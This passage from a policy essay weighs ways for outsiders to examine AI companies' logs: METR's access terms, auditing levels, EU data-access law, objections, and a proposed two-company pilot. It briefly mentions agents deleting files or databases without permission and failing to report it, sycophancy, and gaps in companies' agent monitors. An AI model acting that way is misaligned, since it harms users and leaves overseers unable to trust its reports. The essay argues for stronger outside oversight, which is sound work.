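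Part of METR's defence is that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports (METR). METR's *Updates* also records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. The $400,000 of credits METR used at OpenAI would be less than 1% of that.

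METR could therefore afford to pay for its own computing, and probably should, since it also uses the free credits for its general research and engineering. But it cannot buy access to a company's transcripts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) does not count evaluators as independent if they depend on the company financially or operationally. An organisation that needs repeated invitations to do its work comes close to operational dependence, even if no money changes hands.

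METR has nevertheless criticised its hosts in public. In November it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to redact that review too. METR staff have also published weaknesses they found in both companies' systems for monitoring their agents.

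These examples are good evidence that METR is willing to disagree, but weaker evidence that it would publish something disastrous for a company, or that another company would invite it in if it did. The problem is mainly the terms of access, so replacing METR with a different organisation would not solve it.

### Donation, transparency reports and direct sharing

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation, describes three ways to get data on how people use AI: users donate their conversations, companies publish transparency reports, or companies share data directly with researchers.

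Donation gives the company the least control. Researchers pick the question and recruit the participants, and the company cannot easily stop a user from handing over a copy of a chat. But the researchers get only the conversations people choose to donate, as with the 19 people who had suffered delusions. Business customers are also unlikely to donate records that contain their secrets.

With a transparency report, the company makes every choice about what to measure and publish. It can count events across all its traffic, which donors could never do, but outsiders have to take the numbers on trust. OpenAI was able to report a 65% reduction in bad replies without giving the starting rate because nobody else had decided what it had to report.

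Direct sharing can be better or worse than either, depending on who runs it. YODA approves requests itself, but companies decide which trials to list and can withdraw them, as Medtronic did.

Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR is the nearest AI equivalent. The researchers brought their own questions, but Anthropic approved the designs, selected the conversations and ran the analysis. An independent platform could take over the approvals without moving any logs off Anthropic's servers. It would also need to choose which conversations to analyse, because a month of chatbot traffic is far too large for anyone to read. YODA does not have this problem, because a clinical trial is a complete dataset.

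### Accredited auditors

Financial auditors see confidential accounts and publish only an opinion, which investors trust partly because the auditors follow common standards. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed something similar in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four AI assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

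A label of this kind would have helped readers of METR's reports. The six days at OpenAI's offices, with transcripts that OpenAI selected, belong near the bottom of the scale. The 11 weeks at Anthropic might rank higher. A level based only on what the auditors saw would not reflect the redactions, so a second label could show how much of the evidence the public can check.

Auditors also need agreed methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Solaiman added that an evaluator who tests a model without its surrounding software may miss much of what an agent can do.

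Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict would therefore rest on private judgement, and other researchers could not learn from it. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

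This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it is less of a problem for simple claims about logs. If Anthropic reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal advice, an auditor could have people grade a new sample and see whether the figure is about right. That requires a clear definition of sycophancy but no agreement on how much is acceptable.

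Companies normally pay their financial auditors and can replace them, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. An AI regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding and independence.

### Access compelled by law

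The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to public health or elections.

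If the regulator approves, the platform has to provide the data or ask for a change within 15 days. It can object that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The company therefore has to persuade a public official that something is secret, whereas under METR's terms Anthropic decides this itself.

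The law covers some chatbots because they are part of a larger service. Grok, for example, is built into the social network X, which the EU has designated as a very large platform. A standalone chatbot fits less easily, because the law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, and most chats are private.

ChatGPT's search function could count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025, far above the threshold, but the duty to share data begins only once the European Commission formally designates a service. Even if the Commission designates the search function, the duty might not cover coding agents or business customers' use of OpenAI's models through its API, which is where an agent can delete a database.

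Other legal powers give access to fewer people. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but they work on the Commission's questions. Courts can compel disclosure of far more data, as with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but only to the parties to a case.

A law can force a company to hand over records, but it can't make the company helpful. METR's investigators got most of their transcripts only because OpenAI searched again after the investigators found gaps. A hostile company might have done only what the original request strictly required. Legal compulsion is therefore most useful as a threat that makes companies more willing to accept reasonable voluntary terms.

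### Objections to sharing logs

Protecting trade secrets justifies withholding some records more than others. Data on training and computing power could help a competitor, and much of METR's November assessment concerned these topics. Disclosing the share of customer tasks in which an agent deleted the wrong file would embarrass a company but would not help its rivals build a better model.

Chains of thought are harder to share because competitors can use them to train their own models. Outsiders could read them on the company's computers and publish only the labels they assign and a few short quotations. Keeping the chains of thought there would also reduce the risk of theft from an outside organisation, which is real given METR's own security lapses.

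Logs can also contain dangerous material, such as working malware, instructions for making a weapon or somebody's passwords. A company could reasonably keep most researchers away from this material. But removing every conversation that its safety filters flagged would also remove cases in which a model wrongly helped an attacker. It would be better to send the flagged conversations to a few readers with security clearance, and to publish how many there were.

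The effect on user trust is largely unknown. Some people, including people who benefit from a chatbot's advice, might stop telling it about their health if they thought a researcher could read the conversation. The risk to each user from a random sample is small. If researchers read 20,000 of 100 million conversations, each conversation has a one in 5,000 chance of being selected, but people may not find this reassuring. A company could test their reaction by telling a random half of its new users about the research and comparing how the two groups use the service.

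The hardest objection to answer is that companies will log less if they have to share their logs. A company that deletes everything after a day has little to share that could embarrass it. Companies can only cut so far, because they need logs to fix faults and catch criminals, and Anthropic recently lengthened retention for its most capable models. But a company could easily keep customers' messages and delete the records of what the agent did. Voluntary sharing would make this worse by exposing only the companies that keep good records. A legal minimum for logging that applied to every large developer would remove most of the advantage of keeping less.

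Companies may also fear that shared logs will be used against them in court. YODA forbids researchers to use clinical trial data in litigation, and a platform for sharing AI logs could do the same. But the ban should still allow researchers to tell a company to notify people its agent has harmed, because those people might not otherwise find out.

### A pilot with two companies

A first pilot should cover only customer use and measure how often agents take a damaging action without permission, and how often they then fail to report it. Two companies would take part for one month. A university centre like YODA would run the pilot, and the centre's board would include nobody from either company. The companies would pay the full cost in advance, so that neither could stop paying if it disliked the early results.

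Each company would give the centre a register of all its agent runs that month. The pilot would cover consumers who had agreed to research use and business customers who volunteered. Everyone else's runs would appear only in the register, so readers could see how much of the traffic was missing from the pilot.

Every week the centre would randomly draw eligible runs, reaching 20,000 per company by the end of the month. Drawing weekly would avoid losing runs to a 30-day deletion rule. The company would have to keep each chosen run for a year, along with the developer's instructions and the records of any other agents the run started. It would also hand over any eligible run that led to a customer complaint.

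Two research teams would analyse the same runs on the company's servers without discussing their methods with each other. They would publish their definitions and analysis plans before seeing any text. To find suspicious runs, they would install a downloadable model from another developer on the company's computers.

Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of the 20,000 runs, and the screen catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 3% of the ordinary runs. Each team would have about 770 flagged runs to read. If it also read 1,000 unflagged runs to see what the screen had missed, the reading would take about 590 hours per company, at 20 minutes per run.

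The computing should be affordable. METR spent roughly $300 per transcript at OpenAI, where many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If METR's transcripts averaged two million tokens and an ordinary customer's averaged 50,000, the same kind of analysis would cost each team about $150,000 per company.

The company could ask for redactions only to protect personal data, unfixed security flaws, model architecture or long passages of reasoning. If a team disagreed, a referee with no ties to either side would read the passage and decide within ten working days. Nobody could redact the number of runs or the number of failures, or hide that a redaction had been made. The company could pause the work after a security breach, but the centre would announce the pause and decide when to resume.

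To investigate a serious case, the teams would need more than its transcript. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's list of requirements for a proper investigation includes running the model again in similar situations, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The company should therefore agree beforehand to keep the model available. OpenAI did not keep its model available after the Hugging Face attack.

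| Part of the pilot | Has anyone tried it? |
| --- | --- |
| An independent body approves the research | Yes, for trial data at YODA |
| A company pays for two teams to analyse the same data | Yes, Medtronic did for its bone-growth trials |
| Outsiders read full agent transcripts | Yes, at OpenAI, but from an internal test |
| Outsiders bring questions about customer conversations | Yes, at Anthropic, but they saw only categories and percentages |
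| Outsiders draw a random sample | Partly: METR drew random messages to check OpenAI's transcripts |
| The company can redact only listed categories | Partly: Anthropic announced this in October, but decides what the categories cover |
| An outside referee rules on secrecy | Not for AI logs, though EU regulators can rule on platforms' objections |
| The company provides a register of every run | Not yet |
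| The company cannot end the access alone | Not under any of METR's 2026 terms |

The untried parts take decisions away from the company, so volunteers could be hard to find. The companies that volunteered might also be those with the best-behaved agents. A legislature could deal with both problems by requiring every large developer to accept the same terms after the pilot, with any changes the two teams recommended.
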